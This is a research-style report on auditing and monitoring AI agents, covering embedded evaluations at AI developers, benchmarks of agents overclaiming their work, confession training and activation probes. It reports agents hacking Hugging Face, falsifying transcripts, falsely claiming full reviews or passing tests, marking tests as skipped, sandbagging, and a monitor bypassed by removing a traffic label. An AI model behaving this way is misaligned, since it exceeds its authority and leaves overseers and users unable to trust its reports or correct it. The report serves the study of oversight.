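AI models can also detect that they are being tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the share of cases where OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested in its reasoning rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. The paper also notes that food, drug and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits, which deal with the related problem of organizations tidying up before an inspection.

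### Equipment that inspectors share with the operator

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A second set of instruments for every plant would be expensive and get in the way, so inspectors sometimes use equipment that the operator also relies on. The agency's model safeguards agreement of 1972 allows inspectors to make independent measurements and to check that the operator's instruments work and are correctly calibrated. Establishing that a shared instrument's data are genuine is called *authentication*.

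For example, inspectors can test a scale for uranium cylinders with reference weights kept in their own custody, so the operator can't supply a weight that suits a doctored scale. They can put the scale's electronics in a case that shows damage if opened, and close the case with a seal that is hard to copy. A chip inside the case adds to each reading a *digital signature*, which is a number computed from the reading and a secret key. If anyone later changes the reading without the key, the signature no longer matches. The signature also covers a time stamp, so the operator can't pass off old data as new. The signal then splits, with one copy going to the operator and one to the inspectors, and no path back from the operator's computer.

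These steps establish that a reading came from that scale and that nobody has changed it since. A different material could weigh the same, so inspectors also measure radiation and send samples to the agency's own laboratory to determine what is in the cylinder.

Ownership matters less in this arrangement than the inspectors' ability to check each link themselves. Governments negotiated limits on that ability. Charnock and colleagues note that a country has to consent to each inspector, and that inspectors can go only to agreed points within declared sites.

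### Grading an audit of an AI agent

Most auditing rules treat independence as a yes-or-no question about money and relationships. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead propose grading each audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three separate scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model, version, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote it |
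| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the AI provider, which control the logs |
| 2 | A separate organization that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it commits a record to the log |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, and no route for data | Only someone who can break the secure hardware |

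The evidence scale uses some of the same methods as nuclear safeguards. At grade 2, the software signs each record and commits it to a log that outsiders witness, so later changes are detectable. At grade 3, hardware also proves which program produced the record.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. For example, if a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor runs the audited company's own model (0) on the agent's own account of its work (0), the overall grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this *weakest-link rule* by arguing that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one of a captured auditor, a shared blind spot or a forged log.

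The argument depends on a 2 on one scale being about as strong as a 2 on another, but nobody has calibrated the scales against each other. In the researchers' own model, an internal team with a different AI model and hardware-backed records, graded 1, 3 and 3, does slightly better than an audit graded 2 on all three scales. They therefore recommend publishing all three grades. Averaging them would be worse, because a high score on one scale would hide a zero on another.

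No grade indicates what a record covers. One company applied the scheme to its own service for checking public web addresses and found 74 responses of exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its software would read. A record of such a response could have a valid digital signature and still describe only the start of a longer page. The level transmitter at Texas City likewise covered only the bottom few feet of a 170-foot tower. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. Without such a statement, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed.

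The paper's most quotable figure is that an ordinary internal audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults that an AI agent missed. Nobody measured this. It describes a company team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs, and it follows from values that the researchers chose. They assumed that any one reviewer misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses have a cause that both agents share. The second agent then catches 9.9% of what the first missed. They also assumed that the team reports 60% of what it catches:

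0.6 × 9.9% ≈ 5.9%

The result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under reasonable changes to the shared-cause and reporting values. It also applies to only two of the model's four types of fault. The other two, which include an operator rewriting the log, leave no trace in logs the operator can edit, so the audit finds none of them whatever those values are.

The Gujarat audits suggest that one of the model's chosen values is too high. The model gives an outside firm a 90% chance of reporting what it catches, even when the audited company pays it. With that value, a firm paid this way that uses a different AI model and the best evidence finds and reports at least 77% of each type of fault. Gujarat's auditors reported about 12% of violators, and using that rate instead of 90% would lower the 77% minimum to about 10%. The comparison is rough, since some of those auditors may never have taken proper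 readings and an AI evaluator may care more about its reputation. But it shows that the result depends heavily on a reporting rate that nobody has measured for AI.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models remotely, through the same kind of connection customers use. They could study the model but not how the developer used or supervised it internally. *Embedded* evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices.

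Charnock and colleagues date the first such assessment to March 2026. One person from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was that the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and changing a single software setting removed the label. The monitors' records could have been accurate and complete for the traffic they covered while omitting traffic without the label.

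The next assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then worked at OpenAI for six days to find out how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

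OpenAI defined the period that the inquiry covered. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and a later break-in to its infrastructure. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they said the data were incomplete. They received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

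On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, this inquiry would get middling or low grades. METR is a separate organization, but it had no enforceable right of access. It used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, so OpenAI's models probably did much of the reading, and they may share blind spots with the agents under investigation. OpenAI also supplied the transcripts. Even grade 1 for evidence assumes that an agent can't alter its own log, but METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

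Both companies have since promised more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment to employee-like access. A chief executive's commitment is weaker than a contract or a law, and both promises leave important terms unsettled.

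METR said in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, its proposal from autumn 2026, that it would want to examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. It would also examine whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected and how far AI is speeding up the developer's own research. The work it had published by then was narrower. For example, its review released on 20 October covered one section of Anthropic's August risk report.

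### Disputes over funding, access and publication

METR accepts access and computing credits from AI companies but not payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It therefore avoids the fee that compromised Gujarat's auditors, but it still depends on the companies, because an evaluator that upsets one may not get back in. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR says that its work relies on good relationships with companies. It adds that concern about discouraging future invitations affected its judgement calls on drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

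The same pressure affected an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which included the findings from Anthropic. METR says it offered companies a "silent exit", set a high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Few evaluators disclose this much, and the disclosure makes the report more credible. But if companies can leave quietly, the published assessments will probably look better than a full set would.

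Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, want evaluators who aren't funded by the developer and don't need its cooperation for access. They compare AI with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. They consider the US National Transportation Safety Board a better model. It investigates accidents independently of both the industry and the regulator and publishes its findings in full. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, made the same comparison and blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms.

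There are less drastic options. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It also calls for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for a body to audit the auditors, much as technical staff in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. Evaluators can also set rules for themselves. Apollo Research's *Our norms* bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. Such rules address individuals' conflicts of interest, but not an organization's need to be invited back.

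The OpenAI inquiry had less access than investigators say they need. Charnock and colleagues note that the team could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requests for future cases, including the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should also examine the training process, because tests on the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the model's users did not set. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

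Publication terms determine whether anyone else learns what the evaluators found. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except an agreed description of the engagement. METR's private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. That statement is useful, but readers cannot verify it themselves.

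Amodei has proposed a narrower rule, under which the developer could remove material that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, a security risk or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it looks bad. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a lot, so much would depend on who decides what qualifies. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, state whether any redaction matters to their conclusions and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They also want a route for escalating serious findings that a company ignores, first to a named senior employee, then to the board and, in the worst cases, to a government body. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no such route.

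### The case for in-house monitoring

Developers have good reasons to do their own monitoring. Their staff know the systems. METR called one of the weaknesses it found at Anthropic "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, and Barkett and colleagues, who favour outside oversight, concede that expertise builds up where the development happens. The systems also change constantly, so a copy set up for outsiders soon goes out of date. Finally, an internal team can act immediately when an agent misbehaves, whereas an outsider may need vetting, a company laptop and an escort before starting work.

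Confidentiality is a serious concern too. An evaluator in the building may overhear plans or see training methods that would be valuable to a competitor. An attacker who stole the evaluator's login details could gain access to the model. A court could also order the developer to hand over the evaluator's report, as a US court ordered the bank Capital One to do with a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that volunteers for scrutiny takes on these risks, while a less careful rival avoids them.

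Embedding outside evaluators in a company answers much of the argument about access, because they can see what staff see. In three weeks, one person found weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Embedding also helps protect secrets, since evaluators can work on the company's machines and leave the data in the building. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who must wait before joining a competitor could pose less risk in some respects than employees who can move there directly.

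The argument about speed is a sound reason for developers to run the monitors themselves, but they can still let someone else test them, just as a nuclear plant goes on using a scale that inspectors have sealed and checked. Outside evaluators would need to know what the monitors cover, try to get past them, and see the original records, but they would not have to approve each response to an alarm.

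Continuous presence also has drawbacks. Few organizations can do this work, and people who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticize each other. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant and rotates them for that reason. AI evaluators could do the same, or have off-site colleagues review their findings, but either would take more qualified people than the field has now.

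The unfairness to volunteers is harder to fix by agreement, because a company can always decline. A legal requirement would put all large developers in the same position. Illinois's SB 315 does this in part by requiring an independent third-party audit of their compliance with the law each year. But the developer still hires the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat.

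## What AI agents say they did and what the records show

Outside evaluators have so far spent only days or weeks at AI developers, but people who use AI agents have to judge every piece of work as it comes in. They can draw on three sources. The *final report* is the agent's description of what it did. The *action record* lists the agent's tool calls and their results. The *resulting state* is the condition of the files, accounts or databases after the agent stops.

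An agent's report and the records can disagree. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the code to the project's main repository, while the pull request was linked to the contributor's own copy. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

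As with the valve light at Three Mile Island, a record of the command wasn't enough. Only the pull request itself showed the outcome.

Reports also leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans, action records and final reports in 5,851 real programming sessions. On average, the report mentioned about one in eleven recorded actions, and a language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the record. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a summary needn't list every file the agent opened. It is more worrying that the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports tended to resemble the plan, or commanded state, instead of the work they actually did.

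### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents report accurately how much of a job they did. Their test, OverclaimBench, consists of five tasks in which an agent reviews a set of files:

- planning a software team's next round of work from its backlog
- vetting a collection of mathematical proofs
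- auditing the security of a billing service
- reviewing a configuration for computing infrastructure
- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release

All the tasks were feasible. The tools worked, no files were missing, and each set of files was small enough for every model to process at once. Agents were instructed to report how they had scoped the review, and nothing in the instructions pressured them to cheat.

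Twelve models each attempted every task 20 times. Eight were proprietary and ran in their developers' own command-line programs, and four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

Ordinary software used the action record to determine which files each agent had *touched*. A file counted as touched if the agent's tools had returned at least one line that appeared in no other file; seeing the file's name was not enough. This measure is lenient, because an agent that searched 50 files for a word and got one such line from each would have touched all 50. Even among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Only 19.3% of all runs read every line that the researchers could trace to a single file.

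A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged what each report claimed. It received the agent's final message, any report the agent had saved, and the list of touched and untouched files, but not the action record. Each task also contained one to four planted defects, and the model judged separately whether the agent had reported them.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
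| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading, meaning it claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The type of misleading report also varied by agent. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in another 54. Omitting the gap is less serious than falsely claiming a full review, but these agents had been asked to describe the scope of their review.

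The table also shows that claims of completeness are unreliable in these tasks. Only 366 agents touched every file, so at most 47% of the 775 claims could be true.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects 58.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Most of the difference probably comes from how much the agents read, since they reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. The false claim itself didn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where the defects were harder to find, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

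The judge was a model from the same company as three of the tested models and may have favoured them, although software had already determined which files each agent touched. The design may also have worked against the Claude models, since the researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

The rates come from only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The 80.4% therefore describes long, tedious reviews and shouldn't be applied to everything agents do.

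Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents did better when required to delegate parts of the job to *subagents*, other agents that report back to them. In 1,200 additional runs with six models, this requirement increased the share of reviews that touched every file. It didn't make the reports on incomplete reviews less misleading. With subagents, between 83% and 100% of those reports were misleading, depending on the model. A main agent that uses subagents partly repeats their self-reports, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on such claims without verifying them.

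### Reports from real programming sessions

Tasks in real sessions are more varied than those in a benchmark, and the users have reasons to care about the result. Researchers have counted misreporting in several ways, and the table lists their figures alongside the one from OverclaimBench.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories for *misalignment episodes*, in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or intended and the developer objected. Yang and colleagues checked reports against the records whether or not anyone had objected. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) started from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents.

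| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 incomplete file reviews | Reports that claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports from real sessions | Reports with at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 misalignment episodes | Episodes in which the agent misreported the status of its work | 22.58% |
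| Mittal and colleagues | 6,623 failures described on Reddit | Accounts of agents reporting actions they never took | 10.3% |

These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be ranked or averaged. Tang and colleagues found that agents misreported their work in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer complained, not in 22.58% of all sessions. Their figure leaves out any false report that the developer believed. Mittal and colleagues warn that their Reddit counts don't estimate how common a failure is. In their survey of 73 experienced users, the failures that people rated most serious were also the ones they considered hardest to notice, which suggests that complaints undercount the worst cases.

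The studies of real sessions also overlap in their data. Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used it too, and 5,785 of Tang and colleagues' sessions came from it. If agents behave differently in private company projects, none of the three studies would show it.

Inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, even though episodes of all kinds became less frequent. But the growth was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools, the two types of software they studied. Command-line sessions had a higher share of inaccurate reports and became more common in the later months, so they may account for part of the increase.

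Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 13 misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. In 235 (69.3%), the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after real edits and successful tests. For example, one agent tested a plugin's startup for 19 milliseconds with a simulated client, then assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when its health check had examined the previous version.

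So searching a log for missing actions would catch only some false reports. In the harder cases, the action is in the log and the reviewer has to judge whether it supports the claim. The proportions could differ for false reports that nobody challenged, since this sample includes only those that a user noticed.

### A report that all tests pass

Suppose an agent fixes a bug and ends its report with "all tests pass", but a reviewer finds no test run in the action record.

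The reviewer first has to confirm that the record is complete. A subagent may have run the tests and stored the result in a separate log, so Smyth and colleagues gathered subagents' logs before measuring anything. The tests may also have run automatically as part of the command that builds the software, or on another server.

If none of these explains the gap, the claim is unsupported, though the tests might still pass if someone ran them. Yang and colleagues did not treat a claim as unfaithful just because a test was missing. An agent can accurately report that it changed a setting even if it never tested the change. "All tests pass" is different because it reports the result of a test run that did not take place.

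The reviewer can then run the tests. If they fail, the report was false. Even if they pass, the agent reported a result it didn't have. The reviewer should use a copy of the tests that the agent couldn't edit. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' study said an agent told to make failing tests pass had marked them to be skipped.

Finding a test run in the record doesn't always settle the matter either.

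| What the action record contains | What the reviewer can conclude |
| --- | --- |
| No test run in any log | The agent had no result to report |
| A test command without a result | The agent started the tests, but they may not have finished |
| A pass followed by more edits | An earlier version passed |
| A pass on some tests or with a simulated component | The code worked under those conditions |
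| A full pass on the final version | The claim is true, but the tests may not cover everything the user needs |

### What records need and what they leave out

An action record is an independent check only if the agent can't alter it, so the software that creates the record should store it where the agent can't access it. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. The record also needs to include the full output of each command. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean," but the checker can print that line even when it has found errors.

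Even a complete list of commands and results doesn't show why an agent acted. The record of a deleted file looks the same whether the agent misunderstood the request, obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page or wanted to conceal a mistake. Tang and colleagues could not determine from the session logs what caused about 48% of the inaccurate self-reports. They suggest also saving snapshots of the project's state, which would help identify technical causes but probably not motives.

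Records also miss any channel that the logging software doesn't cover, as with the unlabelled traffic at Anthropic. Commands alone don't show whether an agent stayed within its instructions, because one user can ask for the same command that another prohibits. Violations of explicit instructions were the most common type of episode in Tang and colleagues' study, at 38.33%, and a reviewer can't recognize one without seeing the user's instructions alongside the commands.

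### Monitoring many agents

The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contain 355,942 tool calls, too many for anyone to read by hand. That is about 65 for each session with any recorded actions.

The opinion piece *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that companies don't yet have the systems to monitor agents at scale. Storing every model call and tool call is expensive. The records for a single task may also be spread across several companies that don't share them, and no common format exists for combining them. People have to review the alerts that automated monitors produce, and computer security staff already receive more alerts than they can handle.

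Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* mainly recommends monitoring risky work more closely, based on how much harm an action could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much freedom the agent has. Irreversible actions need a monitor that can stop them beforehand, because checking the resulting state after an agent has transferred money or deleted records may be too late. This could leave far fewer actions to monitor, since only 1,148 of the 355,942 tool calls, or 0.3%, matched Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's pattern for irreversible commands. However, a pattern like that would miss many other harmful actions, including most leaks of private data.

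Companies can also use language models to compare reports with records. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which looks for the kinds of false claim they had found. In a test on 409 reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same underlying model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The researchers scored both against their own judgements, so a mistake in how they defined or labelled unfaithful claims could have made FaithDetector look better than it is.

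Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with their model, and their results show that an automated checker needs its own proof test, as a level switch does. When they checked the model's verdicts on 99 claims by hand, it had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported. They reported this failure and drew no conclusions about how often agents make false claims.

### Training models to report honestly

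Agents' reports are still worth having. They take little effort to produce, since the agent already has its work in front of it, and they can direct a reviewer to the actions that matter. An agent can also explain what it was trying to do, which the action record doesn't show. That explanation may be wrong, and checking it would require evidence from inside the model, such as its activations. When agents in OverclaimBench admitted that a review was incomplete, they warned users without anyone having to read a log.

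Developers can train for this kind of candour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After giving its normal answer, the model is prompted to write a *confession*, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate grading model rewards the confession only for honesty and completeness, and the confession does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another for admitting the cheating.

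*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to work. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Faking earns it more reward on average. If it then tried to fool the confession grader too, it would again have a 50% chance of success. An honest confession should succeed more often than that, and so earn more on average, because the model can easily point out its trick and the grader can easily confirm it.

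OpenAI tested this by training a model to write sentences of particular lengths, using a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to trick the grader by writing false word counts after its sentences. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. From OpenAI's wording, this appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess in 8.8% of the cases where it misbehaved.

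OpenAI found that most of the missed confessions came from confusion and few from attempts to mislead. That is reassuring about the model's honesty, but it leaves a gap in the monitoring, because the same model writes the answer and the confession, and the same misunderstanding can make both wrong. Barak and colleagues note that using the same model may also help, since it can draw on the internal processing behind its answer, but they had not yet tested whether this makes confessions more accurate.

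Further training made confessions better on most tests but apparently worse on one for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. In most of the failures on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a condition that would have blocked its release. Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to use a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved. In tests with GPT-4.1, this cut the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honesty training in a separate component that is switched off during normal work, so it does not affect the model's ordinary behaviour. Confession training, by contrast, changes the parts of the model that also produce its answers.

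Results from OverclaimBench suggest that training for honesty in one setting may not carry over to another. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI had found that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and their reports were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. The test measured the agents' ordinary reports and didn't ask for confessions, so it doesn't show that confessions fail. A model may still have learned that its ordinary reports are rewarded when the work appears finished.

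Smyth and colleagues suggest that training could teach a model to say it has finished a task when it hasn't. On easy tasks, a model that says it has finished usually has, so training rewards both the work and the claim. On long or tedious tasks, the work is harder but the claim is just as easy to make. They did not test this explanation.

If only false claims are punished, an agent could avoid the penalty by reporting very little. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing graders with an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report of the same work. A good grader would prefer the accurate report and give the work itself the same score each time.

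### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model reported poorly on its own work. The company announced the decision on 28 September 2026, having planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on how it "communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". In some tests, it did not accurately disclose its actions.

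Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also less likely than its predecessor to stop before finishing a task. An agent can therefore get better at completing work while its account of the work gets worse, so developers need to measure the two separately. These press accounts don't include how often the model misreported its actions, so its rate can't be compared with those from OverclaimBench.

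OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the deceptive behaviour, then train the same base model further by rewarding correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Rewarding honest reporting requires a grader that can recognize a false report, and a grader often can't do this from the agent's final message alone. Smyth and colleagues recommend comparing the message with trustworthy evidence from the whole run.

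## Measuring an AI agent's internal states from outside

An action record can't show whether an agent that broke a rule misread it or understood it and went ahead anyway. Clearer instructions would fix a misunderstanding but might do nothing for an agent that ignores them. People can ask the agent, but its answer is a self-report. They can also read the numbers the model computes before it acts, and they usually use a probe to do this.

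A probe can be an independent instrument even though it measures activations inside the model. Ordinary software copies the activations as the model computes them, so the agent doesn't choose which ones the probe receives.

A probe is less independent of its builders than a thermometer is. Anyone can check a thermometer in boiling water, but a probe is fitted to examples that somebody labelled "authorized" or "unauthorized". Often the same company trains the model, writes the examples and fits the probe. If its staff overlook a way that an agent could exceed its authority, that case will be missing from both the model's safety training and the probe's training data. Outsiders can't easily fill the gap, because only the developer of a closed model can grant access to its activations.

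### How to build a linear probe

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard method, which is to use labelled examples to fit a simple classifier to the activations at one layer of the model.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, *x*. The researcher runs the example texts through the model, saves these lists from one layer, and labels each example 1 if it has the property of interest and 0 if it doesn't. The probe then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

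*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose there were only two numbers, 1.2 and 0.4, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The score *s* would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and *p* would be about 0.82.

A computer fits the weights by adjusting them until the average penalty over the examples is as low as possible. The penalty is −ln *p* for an example labelled 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) for one labelled 0. A probe that gives a real violation a *p* of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, while one that gives it 0.01 gets 4.6, so confident mistakes count heavily. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model.

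Next, the researcher uses a second set of examples, separate from those used to fit the probe, to choose the threshold above which it raises a flag. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on a third set, preferably one that differs from the first two in the ways that real use will.

A text has many tokens, so the probe also has to combine their scores. Averaging them is simple but works badly on long texts. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that each score 5, and harmless tokens each score −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 2. In a 10,000-token prompt containing the same attack, it is −0.97, and the probe would probably miss it. Taking the highest score gives 5 in both cases, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm.

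Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem at Google DeepMind while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so they trained on short ones and changed how the probe combines its scores for individual tokens. The probe they selected averages the scores within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

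The researchers used separate prompts for fitting the probes, setting thresholds and testing. Every test set differed in kind from the training data. Some contained long documents, for example, and others contained *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The best probes did about as well as the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash at classifying the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probes for most cases and passing the least clear 8% to Gemini gave fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. None of these methods did much against attackers who kept adapting their prompts to the defence.

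### Tasks that differ in one fact

Unauthorized actions are in one respect harder to detect than harmful requests, because the same action may be allowed one day and forbidden the next. To deal with this, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built pairs of tasks that differ only in one fact, which determines whether the agent may take a critical action.

In one pair of scenarios, a finance department wants the monthly cloud-computing bill below $5,000, and stopping a single $3,400 cluster of machines would achieve that. In the unauthorized version, the agent looks up the cluster and reads that another team has reserved it and nobody is allowed to stop it. In the authorized version, the agent is allowed to stop it. All the tools were mock-ups, and the simulated environment itself recorded each violation.

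The researchers ran the open-weight models Qwen3.8, Muse-Glimmer, Gemma-4 and gpt-oss. After reading the decisive fact, the models acted against it in 2% to 13% of episodes, depending on the model. The researchers fitted linear probes on one set of scenarios and tested them on new ones. They compared the probes with a classifier trained on the text the agent had read and written, and with a language model that read the agent's chain of thought.

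The table gives each monitor's *AUROC*, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The researchers compared cases only within the same model and type of task, so a monitor couldn't do well just by recognizing risky tasks.

| Moment and comparison | Probe | Text classifier | Chain-of-thought monitor |
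| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After reading the decisive fact | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Just before acting, against all other cases | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Just before acting, against the agent's other actions | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Just before acting, against the same action when authorized | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

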